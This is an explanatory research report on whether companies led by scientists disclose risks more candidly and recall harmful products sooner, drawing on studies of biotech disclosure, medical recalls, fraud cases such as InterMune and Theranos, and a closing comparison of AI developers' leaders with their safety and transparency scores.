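Trial registry rules specify what a company must post, but the company chooses most of the words it uses to describe its drugs and their risks to investors, so its leaders have more room to be open or secretive. No well-known study compares risk disclosure between scientist-led drug firms and other drug firms. The closest test in biotechnology concerns directors, and it measures how much a firm tells investors about its products, which only partly overlaps with what it tells them about risk.

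### Directors at biotechnology firms

Enache, Parbonetti and Srivastava (2015), in *Are all independent directors created equal?*, examined 410 annual reports that US-listed biotechnology firms filed for 2005 to 2009. They left out firms that disappeared during the period, so the sample lacks some of the worst failures. They read what each firm wrote about every drug it was developing and scored it for detail.

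| What the firm describes | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| How the drug works, its structure and its advantages | 7 |
| The diseases it might treat | 4 |
| Trials so far, including patients, doses and results | 8 |
| Plans for more trials, new uses and partnerships | 9 |
| The number of patients and the size of the market | 2 |

A drug that had reached human trials could earn up to 30 points, and one at an earlier stage could earn up to 22. Enache and colleagues divided each score by its maximum. Maxygen's drug MAXY-G34, for example, scored 18 out of 30, or 0.60. The company earned points for naming the rival drugs it hoped to beat and the doses it had tested, and lost points for omitting the drug's structure and the size of its market.

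This is a weak measure of how candid firms are about danger. A firm earns the last of three points for trial results only if it reports drawbacks as well as benefits, so it could score 29 out of 30 without mentioning any drawbacks. Competitors could use nearly all the information on the list.

Enache and colleagues sorted independent directors into three types. Business experts are current or former senior officers of other companies. Support specialists know a particular field, such as law or finance, but usually lack experience of running a business. Community influentials, such as retired politicians, connect the firm with the wider world. On average, the three types held 33%, 23% and 14% of board seats, respectively.

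The overall share of independent directors had no distinguishable association with disclosure, and neither did any of the three types when a firm's drugs were already in human trials. Differences appeared at firms with many drugs at an earlier stage, when rivals have the most to learn. The coefficients there were −0.318 for support specialists and +0.176 for community influentials, while business experts showed no distinguishable association. If all of a firm's drugs were at this early stage and its board had eight members, about the average, replacing one of the other independent directors with a support specialist would be associated with a disclosure score about 0.04 lower. Replacing one with a community influential would be associated with a score about 0.02 higher. The average score was 0.30.

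Enache and colleagues think that specialists understand how much a disclosure can help competitors, which fits the theory of proprietary cost. In the University of Calgary's *Disclosure of sensitive information swayed by outside directors* (2020), Enache also said that community influentials seem to know less about the downsides of disclosure. If so, firms with these directors were more open because the directors underestimated those downsides, and Merton's norms had little influence.

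The scheme splits scientist leaders between all three types of director. The 2015 paper gives scientists as an example of support specialists and professors as an example of community influentials. It classes Alan Glassberg, a cancer specialist who had retired from the University of California, San Francisco, as a support specialist. Its example of a community influential is Joseph Bower, a professor at Harvard Business School. The published version, *Are all outside directors created equal with respect to firm disclosure policy?* (Enache, Parbonetti and Srivastava, 2020), classes Christopher Henney as a business expert. He has a doctorate in experimental pathology and co-founded the biotechnology firm Immunex. Finding out whether scientists disclose more would require sorting the same directors again by training.

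The published version covers about 100 firms and extends the data to 2016. It also makes a weaker claim about cause and effect. In 2015 Enache and colleagues leaned towards thinking that directors influence disclosure, because directors' backgrounds were not associated with how many early-stage drugs a firm had. That makes it less likely that firms choose directors based on the number of early-stage drugs they have, but a secretive firm might still prefer to appoint lawyers. In 2020 they wrote that they could not tell whether directors change a firm's policy or firms choose directors who suit it.

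Marchetti, Siciliano and Ventoruzzo (2018), in *Disclosing Directors*, found that independent directors seem to increase disclosure, particularly if they have certain professional and educational qualifications. This does not necessarily contradict the result for specialists, because those qualifications need not be scientific, and most of what a listed company discloses is less useful to competitors than the details of an untested drug.

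### Former academics in Chinese companies

Most research on executives who are former academics comes from China, where many professors went into business after economic reforms began in 1978. Ma, Novoselov and colleagues (2019), in *Managerial academic experience, external monitoring and financial reporting quality*, used 6,486 yearly observations of Chinese firms. Firms with a former academic in top management did less to manage their earnings, whether by shifting profits between years on paper or by changing real operations, such as cutting research spending, to reach a target. They were also less likely to have to correct their accounts later.

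The differences were larger at firms with smaller auditors and fewer analysts following them. Ma and colleagues conclude that former academics report truthfully because they want to, even when few people are checking. Merton's account, which relies on such checking, would not predict this.

*Top Management Teams' Academic Experience and Firms' Corporate Social Responsibility Voluntary Disclosure* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) examined whether firms voluntarily published reports on their social and environmental record. It used 13,773 yearly observations of firms from 2008 to 2014 and excluded firms that had to publish such reports by law. Firms with a former academic among their top executives published a report 25.3% of the time, compared with 20.6% for other firms. Controlling for characteristics such as size, profitability and ownership reduced the gap from 4.7 to about 2.5 percentage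 points. The association remained when each firm was compared only with itself over time.

The gap was smaller where firms were under more outside pressure to publish.

| Source of pressure | Gap where pressure was weaker | Gap where pressure was stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 2.9 points (private) | 1.2 points (state) |
| Auditor | 2.6 points (smaller) | 1.1 points (one of the big four) |
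| Stock analysts | 3.5 points (fewer) | 1.1 points (more) |

The measure of academic experience is loose. A team counted as having it if just one executive was a former lecturer in any subject, and the average team had 15 executives. However, the result also held when Ma and colleagues looked only at chief executives. The measure of disclosure is even looser because it records only whether a report exists, so a brochure about charitable donations counts as much as a frank account of a chemical leak.

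Two studies give some reason to expect similar results in the United States. According to He and Hirshleifer, American firms led by people with doctorates also managed their earnings less. In 2015 Cho and colleagues found that large American companies with professors on their boards received higher ratings for social responsibility.

But there are also good reasons to doubt that the Chinese findings apply to American firms. Confucian tradition expects teachers to be moral examples, as Ma and colleagues point out, so Chinese professors may differ from other executives in ways that American professors do not. Listed American firms also face an active regulator and frequent shareholder lawsuits. If outside pressure narrows the gap in the United States as it does in China, little of the gap may remain.

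Many biotechnology firms have no sales, so their investors care much less about this year's earnings than about the next trial. A report on social responsibility also gives competitors little they can use. The Chinese studies make it plausible that former academics keep more honest accounts, but for these reasons they are weak evidence that the same people would be candid about a failing drug.

### Chief executives and the wording of risk factors

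No well-known study links a chief executive's scientific training to the tone or content of a company's risk factors. Research on related questions suggests that leaders' backgrounds can affect what companies disclose. Lewis, Walls and Dowell found in 2014 that firms whose chief executives had business degrees were more likely to disclose their carbon emissions than firms led by lawyers. In 2015 Angela Davis and colleagues found that individual managers have a habitual tone in calls with investors, and that some are consistently more upbeat than their firms' results would predict. They tracked managers across companies, a method whose reliability Fee and colleagues had questioned.

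Specificity is a more useful measure of risk factors than tone, because almost all risk factors are gloomy. In 2016 Hope, Hu and Lu measured how often risk factors included details such as names, dates and amounts of money, and found that share prices reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific risk factors. A drug company that names the side effect its doctors are worried about gives investors more to assess than one that only says "Our trial may fail", which is true of every drug company.

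Small biotechnology firms seem to disclose mostly good news when they have a choice. Stephen Lin, who co-wrote a study of British firms, said there was so little bad news that "we couldn't even study it", according to IR Magazine's *Academic criticizes biotech disclosure* (2009). He noted that most drugs fail in trials, so the firms should have had plenty of bad news to report. The study did not compare types of leader, but if scientists ran many of these firms, their training did not lead them to volunteer much of it.

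In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues, then at the FDA, compared 61 of the agency's drug rejection letters with the companies' press releases to see what the companies left out. The companies issued no press release about 11 of the letters, and the releases they did issue covered only 14% of the FDA's individual points. Seven letters mentioned higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one of the matching press releases did.

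Lurie and colleagues had access to letters that were confidential at the time. The FDA has since begun publishing them, so anyone could repeat the comparison and add the chief executive's background. This would test scientist leaders' candor better than counting risk factors does, because it compares what a company told the public with what it knew.

### How a warning can mislead

A warning can be true in general and still mislead investors if it describes something as possible when it has already happened. *Securities Risk Disclosure Lessons for Life Sciences Companies* (Windom, Jungman and Smith, 2025) describes a lawsuit against BioVie, which was running a phase 3 trial of an Alzheimer's drug. BioVie told investors that the trial might be delayed or stopped if there were problems with data quality. According to the investors who sued, an outside auditor had already found that a contractor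 was probably supplying compromised data, and a second auditor later raised similar concerns.

BioVie replied that, when it made the statements, nobody had found problems serious enough to delay or prevent approval. The judge ruled in 2025 that the case could go ahead, reasoning that "a risk may materialize before its consequences". At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support the claim, so the ruling was not a finding that BioVie had misled anyone. The case was still pending in October 2025.

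That same month, another federal judge dismissed a similar lawsuit against BioAge Labs, as Gibson Dunn's *When Should Companies Disclose Drug Safety Risks?* explains. About nine weeks after going public, BioAge stopped a phase 2 trial of its weight-loss drug because 11 participants had raised liver enzymes, a possible sign of liver damage. Investors argued that BioAge should have warned them about this particular risk because a participant in an earlier trial had the same problem.

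The judge disagreed. The earlier case was mild, went away without treatment and was the only one among 265 people in eight phase 1 trials. In a mouse study, the drug had lowered the enzymes. The investors then argued, much as in the BioVie case, that BioAge had described a risk as hypothetical after it had materialised. The judge rejected that argument and dismissed the lawsuit for good in March 2026. The investors appealed later that month.

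BioAge's chief executive, Kristen Fortney, has a doctorate in medical biophysics, while BioVie's chief executive, Cuong Do, is a former management consultant. The judges were assessing what each company allegedly knew, and the alleged warning signs at BioVie were much stronger, so it would be a mistake to credit the executives' training for the different outcomes.

Scientific training could even make a leader slower to warn investors. Researchers learn not to claim an effect until the data make chance an unlikely explanation, usually by reaching statistical significance. But the test in American securities law is whether a reasonable investor would consider the information important. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a company's argument that it did not have to disclose reports of its cold remedy causing people to lose their sense of smell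 because there were too few to be statistically significant. A scientist who follows Merton's norm of organised scepticism might sincerely regard such reports as noise and leave them out. Nobody seems to have tested whether scientist leaders do this more often than other leaders.

The two lawsuits also show why researchers cannot judge candour from the text of an annual report alone. If an audit finds bad data in March, the sentence "our trial may be delayed" is honest in January but misleading in June. Researchers need to know what the company knew and when, which often becomes public only through a lawsuit.

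### What individual cases can show

W. Scott Harkonen, a physician, ran the biotechnology company InterMune from 1998 to 2003. The company was testing its drug Actimmune against idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. The trial missed its main goal and all ten secondary goals, according to *InterMune, Inc. and Roche Holdings, Inc. v. W. Scott Harkonen, M.D.* (Cook, 2024), a Delaware judge's decision in a later dispute over Harkonen's legal bills. In August 2002, Harkonen nevertheless issued a press release saying the drug helped patients live longer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former InterMune CEO Sentenced for False & Misleading Statements* quotes the release's subheading, "Reduces Mortality by 70% in Patients With Mild to Moderate Disease".

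The 70% came from patients with milder disease, among whom about 5% of those on the drug died, compared with about 16% of those on the placebo. In the whole trial, 16 of 162 patients on the drug died, against 28 of 168 on the placebo, a gap that could plausibly be due to chance. InterMune had picked out the milder group after seeing the results, which made a chance finding more likely. If a drug does nothing and a company runs 20 independent comparisons, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant (1 − 0.95²⁰). InterMune later ran a larger trial in patients with mild to moderate disease and stopped it in 2007 because the drug was not helping them live longer.

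A jury convicted Harkonen of wire fraud in 2009 and acquitted him of misbranding the drug. In 2011 a judge sentenced him to three years' probation, including six months of home confinement, and a $20,000 fine. InterMune had already agreed to pay nearly $37 million over its marketing of the drug.

Harkonen asked for a new trial, citing a brief in which the government had told the Supreme Court that statistical evidence is not the only reliable sign of causation. The judge refused because the brief did not change the fact that Harkonen had misrepresented the clinical trial. His appeals failed, and the Supreme Court twice declined to hear the case.

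President Trump pardoned Harkonen on January 19, 2021, but a Delaware judge held in 2023 that a pardon "does not erase the conviction or operate as a determination of innocence" (Delaware Courts). In 2024 Cook ruled that Harkonen must repay $5.9 million that InterMune had spent settling with insurers over the cost of his defence.

Elizabeth Holmes, who founded the blood-testing company Theranos, left Stanford University at 19 without a degree and had no scientific credentials. In 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors about what the company's technology could do, but acquitted her of the charges concerning patients. A judge sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison. Another jury convicted Ramesh Balwani, the company's former president, of defrauding both investors and patients. An appeals court upheld both convictions in February 2025.

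Theranos had directors whose scientific training might have led them to ask Holmes harder questions. At various times they included William Frist, a heart surgeon, and William Foege, an epidemiologist who had led the US Centers for Disease Control. But some of the employees who raised the alarm had worked in the company's laboratories. Scientific knowledge seems to have helped most when the person who had it could see the test results.

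In September 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission accused Cassava Sciences, which was developing a drug for Alzheimer's disease, of misleading investors about a phase 2 trial. It also charged a neuroscientist, former senior vice-president Lindsay Burns, and a non-scientist, former chief executive Remi Barbier, whose graduate degree was in business. The commission alleged that Burns had selected a subset of patients whose memory appeared to improve, and that the full data showed no measurable improvement. All three settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Cassava agreed to pay $40 million, and Barbier and Burns paid smaller penalties.

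Harkonen's conviction shows that scientists can mislead investors. But counting such cases isn't enough to show whether scientists do so more or less often than other leaders, because that also depends on how many companies each group runs. Suppose that, out of 1,000 companies, regulators punish two led by scientists and one led by someone else. If scientists run 200 of the companies, their rate is 1%, eight times that of the others. If they run 800, their rate is 0.25%, half that of the others.

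Even a full list of punished companies and a count of all the others would not show whether scientists mislead investors more often than other executives and directors do. Regulators do not catch everyone, and to prove fraud they generally have to show that the person knew a statement was misleading or was reckless about it. That may be easier to show for a physician who analysed the data than for a former salesman who can say he trusted his experts. Scientists could therefore appear more often in court records even if they did not mislead investors more often.

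## Do scientist leaders act faster when a product may cause harm?

Nobody appears to have tested whether medical companies run by scientists or physicians recall dangerous products sooner, receive fewer FDA warning letters or withdraw unsafe drugs earlier. The records needed for such a test exist, and researchers have used them to study leaders' previous jobs, sex, shareholdings, time in office and politics, but not their scientific training.

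### Why study recalls?

Recalls can reveal something about a company's leaders because executives, not the FDA, decide on nearly all of them, according to The Conversation and the University of Illinois' *CEO stock ownership affects medical device recall timing*. Recalls are also common enough to study statistically. *The effects of lobbying on the FDA's recall classification* reports 720 drug recalls and 396 device recalls in 2019.

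Companies have to tell the FDA when they first learned of a defect, so researchers can calculate how long they took to issue a recall. Alex Mills, a professor of operations management quoted in *Newer consumer product industry CEOs more likely to issue recalls than veteran leaders* (2021), put the average at about 90 days.

Time-to-recall counts only the days after a company notices the problem. Suppose two companies start selling the same faulty pump on the same day. One studies complaints closely, notices the fault after 30 days and recalls the pump on day 100. The other notices after 120 days and recalls it on day 150. The second company has the better time-to-recall, 30 days against 70, although its patients used the faulty pump for 50 days longer. If scientist leaders are good at spotting problems in data, this measure could make them look slow.

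The number of recalls is even harder to interpret. A company may have few recalls because its products are good or because it keeps quiet about defects.

Chief executives have a personal reason to keep quiet. *CEO turnover after product-harm crises* found that firms were more likely to replace their chief executive after a recall, especially a proactive one. Waiting can also save the company money, because a company that knows the cause of a defect may be able to recall one batch instead of everything it has sold. Today's Medical Developments describes a study of managers in the device industry, some of whom seemed to hesitate until they understood the cause. A scientist might find the cause sooner than other leaders, but might also insist on finding it when patients would be safer with an immediate recall.

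### Researchers and marketers in charge

The closest test of scientific leadership comes from a study of lobbying. *Corporate lobbying and product recalls* (Giannetti and Srinivasan, 2022) covers 86 listed US device makers and the 3,145 recalls they made between 2005 and 2018. It classes a chief executive as having a research background if an earlier job title contained a term such as "R&D", "research" or "technology", and a marketing background if one contained a word such as "marketing", "sales" or "customer". This measures past jobs, not training, so a surgeon who rose through sales would count as a marketer.

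Giannetti and Srinivasan expected marketers to protect customers and the brand from recalls. They expected former researchers to put technical sophistication ahead of safety, partly to build their reputations among other technical people.

A chief executive's research background made no detectable difference to the number of recalls. Firms led by someone with that background had an estimated 8% fewer recalls (converted from logarithms), but the data are compatible with anything from about 34% fewer to 29% more. Only 14% of the 696 yearly observations involved such a leader, equivalent to about a dozen firms having one for the whole study period.

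A marketing background mattered mainly at firms certified under ISO 13485, an international standard for managing the quality of medical devices. Giannetti and Srinivasan treated certification as a sign that a firm emphasised safety. Among firms whose new devices were all variations on older ones, certified firms had about 29% fewer recalls than uncertified firms when the chief executive had a background in neither marketing nor research. The difference was about 61% when the chief executive came from marketing and about 50% when the chief executive was a former researcher. The estimate for former researchers is too imprecise to distinguish from the 29%, but it doesn't support the prediction that researchers would neglect safety.

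The firms that spent more on lobbying the FDA were less likely to be certified and had more recalls. Certification seems to help most when a marketer leads the firm, so Giannetti and Srinivasan conclude that firms led by marketers lose the most when lobbying makes them complacent about safety.

Firms led by former researchers were less likely to be certified after adjustment for other differences, which looks worse for scientists. This result seems fragile, because the correlation was close to zero before this adjustment. Giannetti and Srinivasan also relied on annual reports to identify certified firms, and those reports may not mention every certificate.

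Giannetti and Srinivasan also measured the power of research executives within senior management, based on their number, pay, rank and responsibilities. An increase of one standard deviation in this power was associated with about 16% more recalls. Powerful research executives may push risky products onto the market, or they may be more willing to admit to defects. The study did not measure how quickly firms acted, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

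It also could not use firm fixed effects because some firms had no recalls, so the estimates partly reflect lasting differences between firms. Three firms (Stryker, Medtronic and Zimmer Biomet) made 40% of the recalls.

Giannetti and Srinivasan found fewer recalls at firms that concentrated on novel devices, perhaps because clinical trials catch problems before the product goes on sale. The FDA usually requires trials for novel, high-risk devices, but clears many other new devices without them because they are "substantially equivalent" to older ones. If former researchers steer their firms towards novel devices, they may prevent recalls in a way that the study's controls hide.

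Executives' experience in making and shipping products is more clearly linked to recalls. *The Impact of Executives with Supply Chain Management and Operations Management Experience*, a 2017 dissertation by Paraskevas, studied 485 firms using US consumer product records. It found that firms with this experience in top management had fewer recalls and made them faster. *Supply chain in the C suite* (Cotta, 2021) also found fewer recalls at firms with a chief supply chain officer, especially at larger firms.

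Companies that already take quality seriously may be more likely to hire people who know how a factory works. Still, these results make it plausible that this knowledge helps more with recalls than scientific training does, since someone who can spot a flaw in a clinical trial may not know why a seal keeps leaking.

### Women on the board

The recall study with the strongest design concerns female directors. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions*, by Kaitlin Wowak, George Ball, Corinne Post and David Ketchen, analysed 4,271 recalls by 92 listed medical companies between 2002 and 2013. According to University of Notre Dame's *Female directors are quicker to recall dangerous medical products, study shows*, companies with women on the board made the most serious recalls 28 days sooner than those with all-male boards. This was a 35% reduction, which implies about 52 days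 instead of 80.

Post, Ketchen and colleagues (2020) report in *Adding women to corporate boards improves decisions about medical product safety* that firms made serious recalls sooner only when their boards had at least two women, and sooner still when they had three.

Companies with at least one woman on the board made 120% more recalls for minor faults, such as misprinted labels. Executives had told the researchers that such faults were easy to hide from regulators. The extra recalls probably mean that these companies hid fewer faults, since appointing a woman to the board is unlikely to cause more of them.

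Harvard Kennedy School's *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* compares each company with itself as its board changed, controlling for factors including sales, number of products, research spending and past recalls. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of women on the board was associated with serious recalls happening 16 days sooner. The researchers obtained the dates from senior FDA officials.

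Even so, a board that decided to modernise might have appointed more women and tightened its safety procedures in the same year. Post and colleagues say they aren't sure why companies with more women acted faster. They suggest that women may be more averse to risk or more inclined to follow rules, or that men become more cautious when women join them.

The same method could test the effect of scientific leadership. A researcher would replace the share of women with the share of directors who trained as scientists or physicians, and keep the rest of the analysis.

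### Shares, options and time in office

Chief executives who own more of their company seem to recall products later. *CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties* examined 2,144 device recalls by 50 listed companies between 2002 and 2015. Ujjal Mukherjee, one of its authors, told the University of Illinois that a 2% increase in a chief executive's share of the company was associated with a 26-day delay. *Device recall delays linked to CEO stock shares, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, treats this as two percentage points, such as a rise from 1% to 3%. The delay was longer for more dangerous defects.

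The delays did not seem to protect shareholders' wealth. The average fall in share price after a recall was nearly twice as large when firms waited three more weeks. Executives may not have known this, or may have hoped the defect would prove minor. Delayed recalls may also involve worse defects, which would explain some of the extra fall.

The researchers matched similar companies as a check, but a large stake may still reflect some other trait, such as the company being young and having few staff working on product quality. The result is relevant to scientist founders because they often own large stakes. It also resembles Guenzel and Liu's finding about share-based wealth and late drug projects.

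Share options give executives a different incentive, because they gain value when the share price rises but cannot fall below zero. *CEO stock option pay may increase product safety problems* (Adam Wowak, 2015) describes a study of 386 chief executives at FDA-regulated companies between 2004 and 2011. Companies that gave their chief executives a larger proportion of their pay in options were more likely to have a recall the following year. NC State University notes that the sample covered food, beverage and device companies and excluded the least serious recalls.

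Founders were "more or less immune" to this effect, according to Wowak, perhaps because they care more about protecting the company than about a large payout. A scientist founder might therefore take fewer risks with quality than a hired executive with the same stock options. But a large shareholding might also make the founder slower to recall a defective product.

A chief executive's time in office also matters, at least for consumer products. *CEO Tenure and Recall Risk Management in the Consumer Products Industry* (Mayo, Ball and Mills, 2022) covers 125 listed companies that had 307 new chief executives and 584 voluntary recalls between 1992 and 2016. Recalls were 77% more common during roughly the first three years of a chief executive's tenure than later.

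Mayo and colleagues think new leaders can blame a predecessor for the defect, while established leaders would take the blame themselves. The pattern was stronger when the predecessor had left under poor circumstances. If defects were equally common under new and established leaders, and new leaders announced all of them, established leaders would leave more than two in five unannounced. But a board may replace a chief executive because quality has slipped, so new leaders may inherit more defects.

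The tenure study covers products such as treadmills, whose regulator is less strict than the FDA and does not collect the date when a company learns of a defect. If the pattern also holds for medical products, it could affect comparisons of scientist leaders with others, because a founder has no predecessor to blame and inventor CEOs tend to stay in office longer.

### Fewer recalls but slower ones

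An executive trait can go with both better products and slower recalls. *The Politics of Product Safety*, published in 2025, used political donations to measure how liberal or conservative the top executives of 88 medical companies were. The companies issued 4,072 serious recalls between 2002 and 2015. Those whose executives were one standard deviation more liberal than average issued 1.10 fewer serious recalls a year but took 22 days longer to start them.

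The more liberal companies also had fewer reports of patients harmed by quality problems, so their lower number of recalls probably reflects safer products and not just companies failing to disclose problems. The slower recalls are harder to explain, because executives who care about customers' safety should want to act quickly.

If scientist leaders are good at preventing simple defects, the mix of defects that remain could explain some of the delay. Suppose every company takes 20 days to recall a product with a simple defect and 120 days for a complicated one. A company with five recalls of each kind takes 70 days on average. A more careful company prevents three of the simple defects, leaving two simple recalls and five complicated ones. Its average is about 91 days, although it handles each kind of defect just as quickly.

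The studies of leaders' gender, shareholdings and politics all used recalls of FDA-regulated products from largely the same years, and probably many of the same companies, so they do not provide independent evidence about each trait. The traits also tend to go together, so a study of scientific training would need to measure the others too.

### Vioxx, Relyvrio and Elevidys

A recall usually deals with a fault in how a company made or labelled a product. When the medicine itself may be harmful or useless, the company must decide whether to add a warning, restrict sales or withdraw it. Such decisions are too rare for the statistical methods used to study recalls, but individual cases can show who knew what, who decided and how long the decision took.

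| | Merck: Vioxx | Amylyx: Relyvrio | Sarepta: Elevidys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was chief executive? | Raymond Gilmartin, who had a business degree | Joshua Cohen and Justin Klee, founders and inventors | Douglas Ingram, a lawyer |
| What was the first major warning? | More heart attacks in a trial, March 2000 | A failed phase 3 trial, March 2024 | A patient's death, announced March 2025 |
| Who decided to act? | Merck, after an outside safety board stopped a trial | Amylyx, which had promised to do so | Sarepta, after the FDA asked it to |
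| How long after the first major warning? | 4½ years | 27 days | 4 months |
| How long after the final prompt? | About a week | 27 days | 4 days |

**Vioxx** was a painkiller for arthritis that Merck began selling in 1999. In March 2000 Merck learned the results of a trial that tested it against naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 patients. By the final count, 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen. Edward Scolnick, the physician who ran Merck's research, wrote in an email that month that the cardiovascular events were "clearly there" and attributed them to the way the drug worked.

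Merck later said that other data had changed Scolnick's mind. Its trials against a placebo had not shown a clear excess of heart attacks, so its scientists concluded that naproxen had been protecting patients' hearts. The naproxen trial had no placebo group, so it alone could not show whether one drug was causing heart attacks or the other was preventing them. Critics asked why Merck had not quickly run a trial designed to find out.

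Merck gave the results to the FDA, and Vioxx's label included them from April 2002. In September 2004 the outside board monitoring another trial, this time against a placebo, recommended stopping the trial. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events were about twice as common among patients taking Vioxx. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide about a week later.

Merck said it could have kept selling Vioxx with a stronger warning, but that withdrawing it was the responsible course because patients had alternatives. Gilmartin told a Senate committee that his wife had taken the drug until the day Merck withdrew it. David Graham, an FDA scientist whose research had pointed to serious heart risks, thought the company and his own agency had acted far too late. *Why PLoS Sponsored a Roundtable of Medical Whistleblowers* (2005) lists him among the most prominent medical whistleblowers of the time.

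Scolnick, an accomplished scientist, noticed the danger almost immediately but then accepted an explanation that favoured the drug, so Gilmartin's lack of scientific training does not explain the delay well. Scolnick may have had the attachment Chamberlin warned about, or he may have honestly misread ambiguous evidence.

**Relyvrio** was Amylyx's treatment for ALS, a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Cohen and Klee came up with the idea as students at Brown University. They count as inventor CEOs, but a study limited to leaders with doctorates or medical degrees would exclude them. The FDA approved the drug in September 2022, based largely on a trial with 137 participants. Shortly before the approval, Klee said at a public meeting that Amylyx was prepared to withdraw Relyvrio if a larger trial failed.

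On March 8, 2024, Amylyx announced that the larger trial, with 664 participants, had found no benefit over a placebo. It stopped promoting Relyvrio at once, and on April 4 it said it would take the drug off the market and cut about 70% of its staff. Amylyx said it had based the withdrawal on the trial results and on discussions with regulators and people with ALS. Patients already taking the drug who wanted to continue could get it free.

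Relyvrio was Amylyx's only product on the market, with sales of about $381 million in 2023. Guedj and Scharfstein's findings about single-drug companies suggest that its founders would hold on to it. Their decision to give it up is therefore evidence against the idea that inventors cannot let go of their discoveries, but the evidence is weak. Klee's public promise had made it hard to do anything else, and the company's shares had already lost most of their value on the day of the results. The trial also raised no new safety concerns, so the company was responding quickly to a drug that didn't work, not to one that was injuring people.

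**Elevidys** is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that gradually destroys boys' muscles. Ingram ran Sarepta, and Louise Rodino-Klapac, a scientist who had helped invent the therapy, led the company's research. In March 2025 Sarepta announced that a teenager who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after treatment. In June it announced a second such death and stopped shipments for patients who could no longer walk.

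In July, news outlets reported that a man had died of liver failure in a trial of a related Sarepta gene therapy. Sarepta said it had already told the FDA about the death, but it had not mentioned it in a major announcement to investors that week. On July 18 the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys and said the company had refused.

Sarepta said its data showed no new safety problem among patients who could still walk. Three days later it agreed to a temporary pause from July 22. It said the pause would give it time to answer the FDA's questions, and Ingram stressed the need for a good working relationship with the agency.

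On July 28 the FDA recommended that Sarepta resume shipments for patients who could walk. The agency had investigated the death of a boy in Brazil and concluded that the therapy had not caused it. In November the FDA limited Elevidys to patients who can walk and added its most prominent type of warning, about liver failure.

The FDA eventually accepted the distinction that Sarepta had drawn in July, but that does not settle whether Sarepta should have refused the request. Elevidys had missed the main goal of its phase 3 trial, so its benefits were uncertain too, and a short pause did patients little harm while the agency investigated. A long pause could have harmed them more if the therapy works, because boys with Duchenne lose muscle that they cannot regain.

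## Do AI developers led by scientists behave differently?

AI developers do not leave the kind of records that made the drug studies possible. No public register lists every test a frontier AI developer runs on its models, or the date it first learned of a dangerous fault. Anyone comparing these companies' leaders has to rely on grades from outside panels, filings for investors and a few well-publicised decisions. There are only about ten such companies, so the answer can depend on whether a researcher counts one chief executive as a scientist.

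### Which developers do scientists lead?

| Developer | Leader | Training | Research doctorate? | Worked as a researcher? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Physics | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Neuroscience | Yes | Yes |
| Alphabet, its parent | Sundar Pichai | Engineering and business | No | No |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Left university without a degree | No | No |
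| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Left university without a degree | No | No |
| xAI | Elon Musk | Physics and economics (bachelor's) | No | No |
| Mistral (France) | Arthur Mensch | Machine learning | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai (China) | Zhang Peng | Computer science | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba (China) | Eddie Wu | Computer science (bachelor's) | No | No |
| DeepSeek (China) | Liang Wenfeng | Engineering (master's) | No | Arguably |
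| Moonshot (China) | Yang Zhilin | Computer science | Yes | Yes |

Other measures of scientific leadership would change the list. Zuckerberg and Musk have patents, so they are inventor CEOs, although neither trained as a researcher. OpenAI would count as scientifically led if we looked at its founders, who included Ilya Sutskever, a computer scientist with a doctorate. Liang made his money running a hedge fund, but he has co-authored several of DeepSeek's research papers.

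Google is the hardest case because two people could count as its leader. Hassabis runs the laboratory that develops its Gemini models, while Pichai runs the company that funds the laboratory, sells the products and reports to investors. Hassabis seems the better choice for a study of research practices, and Pichai for a study of risk disclosure. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarises a book by the journalist Kevin Roose, in which Hassabis expected scientists and world leaders to oversee AI in a laboratory until they had solved the big problems. VandeHei describes him as a scientist "forced to sprint in a race he didn't want". If that is right, his training may be a poor guide to how fast Google releases its models.

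### Safety grades and transparency scores

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven outside experts grade nine AI companies on safety for its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The experts used evidence up to June 3 and graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks (a company's written rules for dealing with dangerous models), existential safety (its plans for AI that could threaten humanity), governance and information sharing. Grades convert to a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

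*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the newest edition, scored 13 companies on openness alone. A company could earn up to 100 points, one for each item it disclosed, such as the sources of its training data, the computing power it used, its tests for risk and its protection for whistleblowers.

| Developer | Led by a scientist? | Safety grade, July 2026 | Transparency score, December 2025 |
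|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 (C+) | 46 |
| OpenAI | No | 2.28 (C) | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | Disputed | 2.01 (C) | 41 |
| Meta | No | 1.32 (D+) | 31 |
| Z.ai | Yes | 0.88 (D-) | – |
| Alibaba | No | 0.87 (D-) | 26 |
| xAI | No | 0.65 (F) | 14 |
| DeepSeek | Disputed | 0.47 (F) | 32 |
| Mistral | Yes | 0.33 (F) | 18 |

The transparency scores for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral combine each company's 2024 score with the change that Wan and colleagues report.

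Anthropic comes first in both columns, which fits the claim Amodei made at Davos. Mistral does not fit it. Mensch has a doctorate and was a researcher at DeepMind, yet his company comes last for safety and second to last of these eight for transparency. The average safety grades depend heavily on who counts as a scientist.

| Who counts as a scientist leader? | Average grade, scientist-led | Average grade, others |
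|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Hassabis, Mensch and Zhang | 1.47 | 1.12 |
| The same, but with Pichai as Google's leader | 1.29 | 1.27 |
| Amodei, Hassabis, Mensch, Zhang and Liang | 1.27 | 1.28 |

The largest of these gaps is about the difference between a C and a C+, and it disappears when one company changes group.

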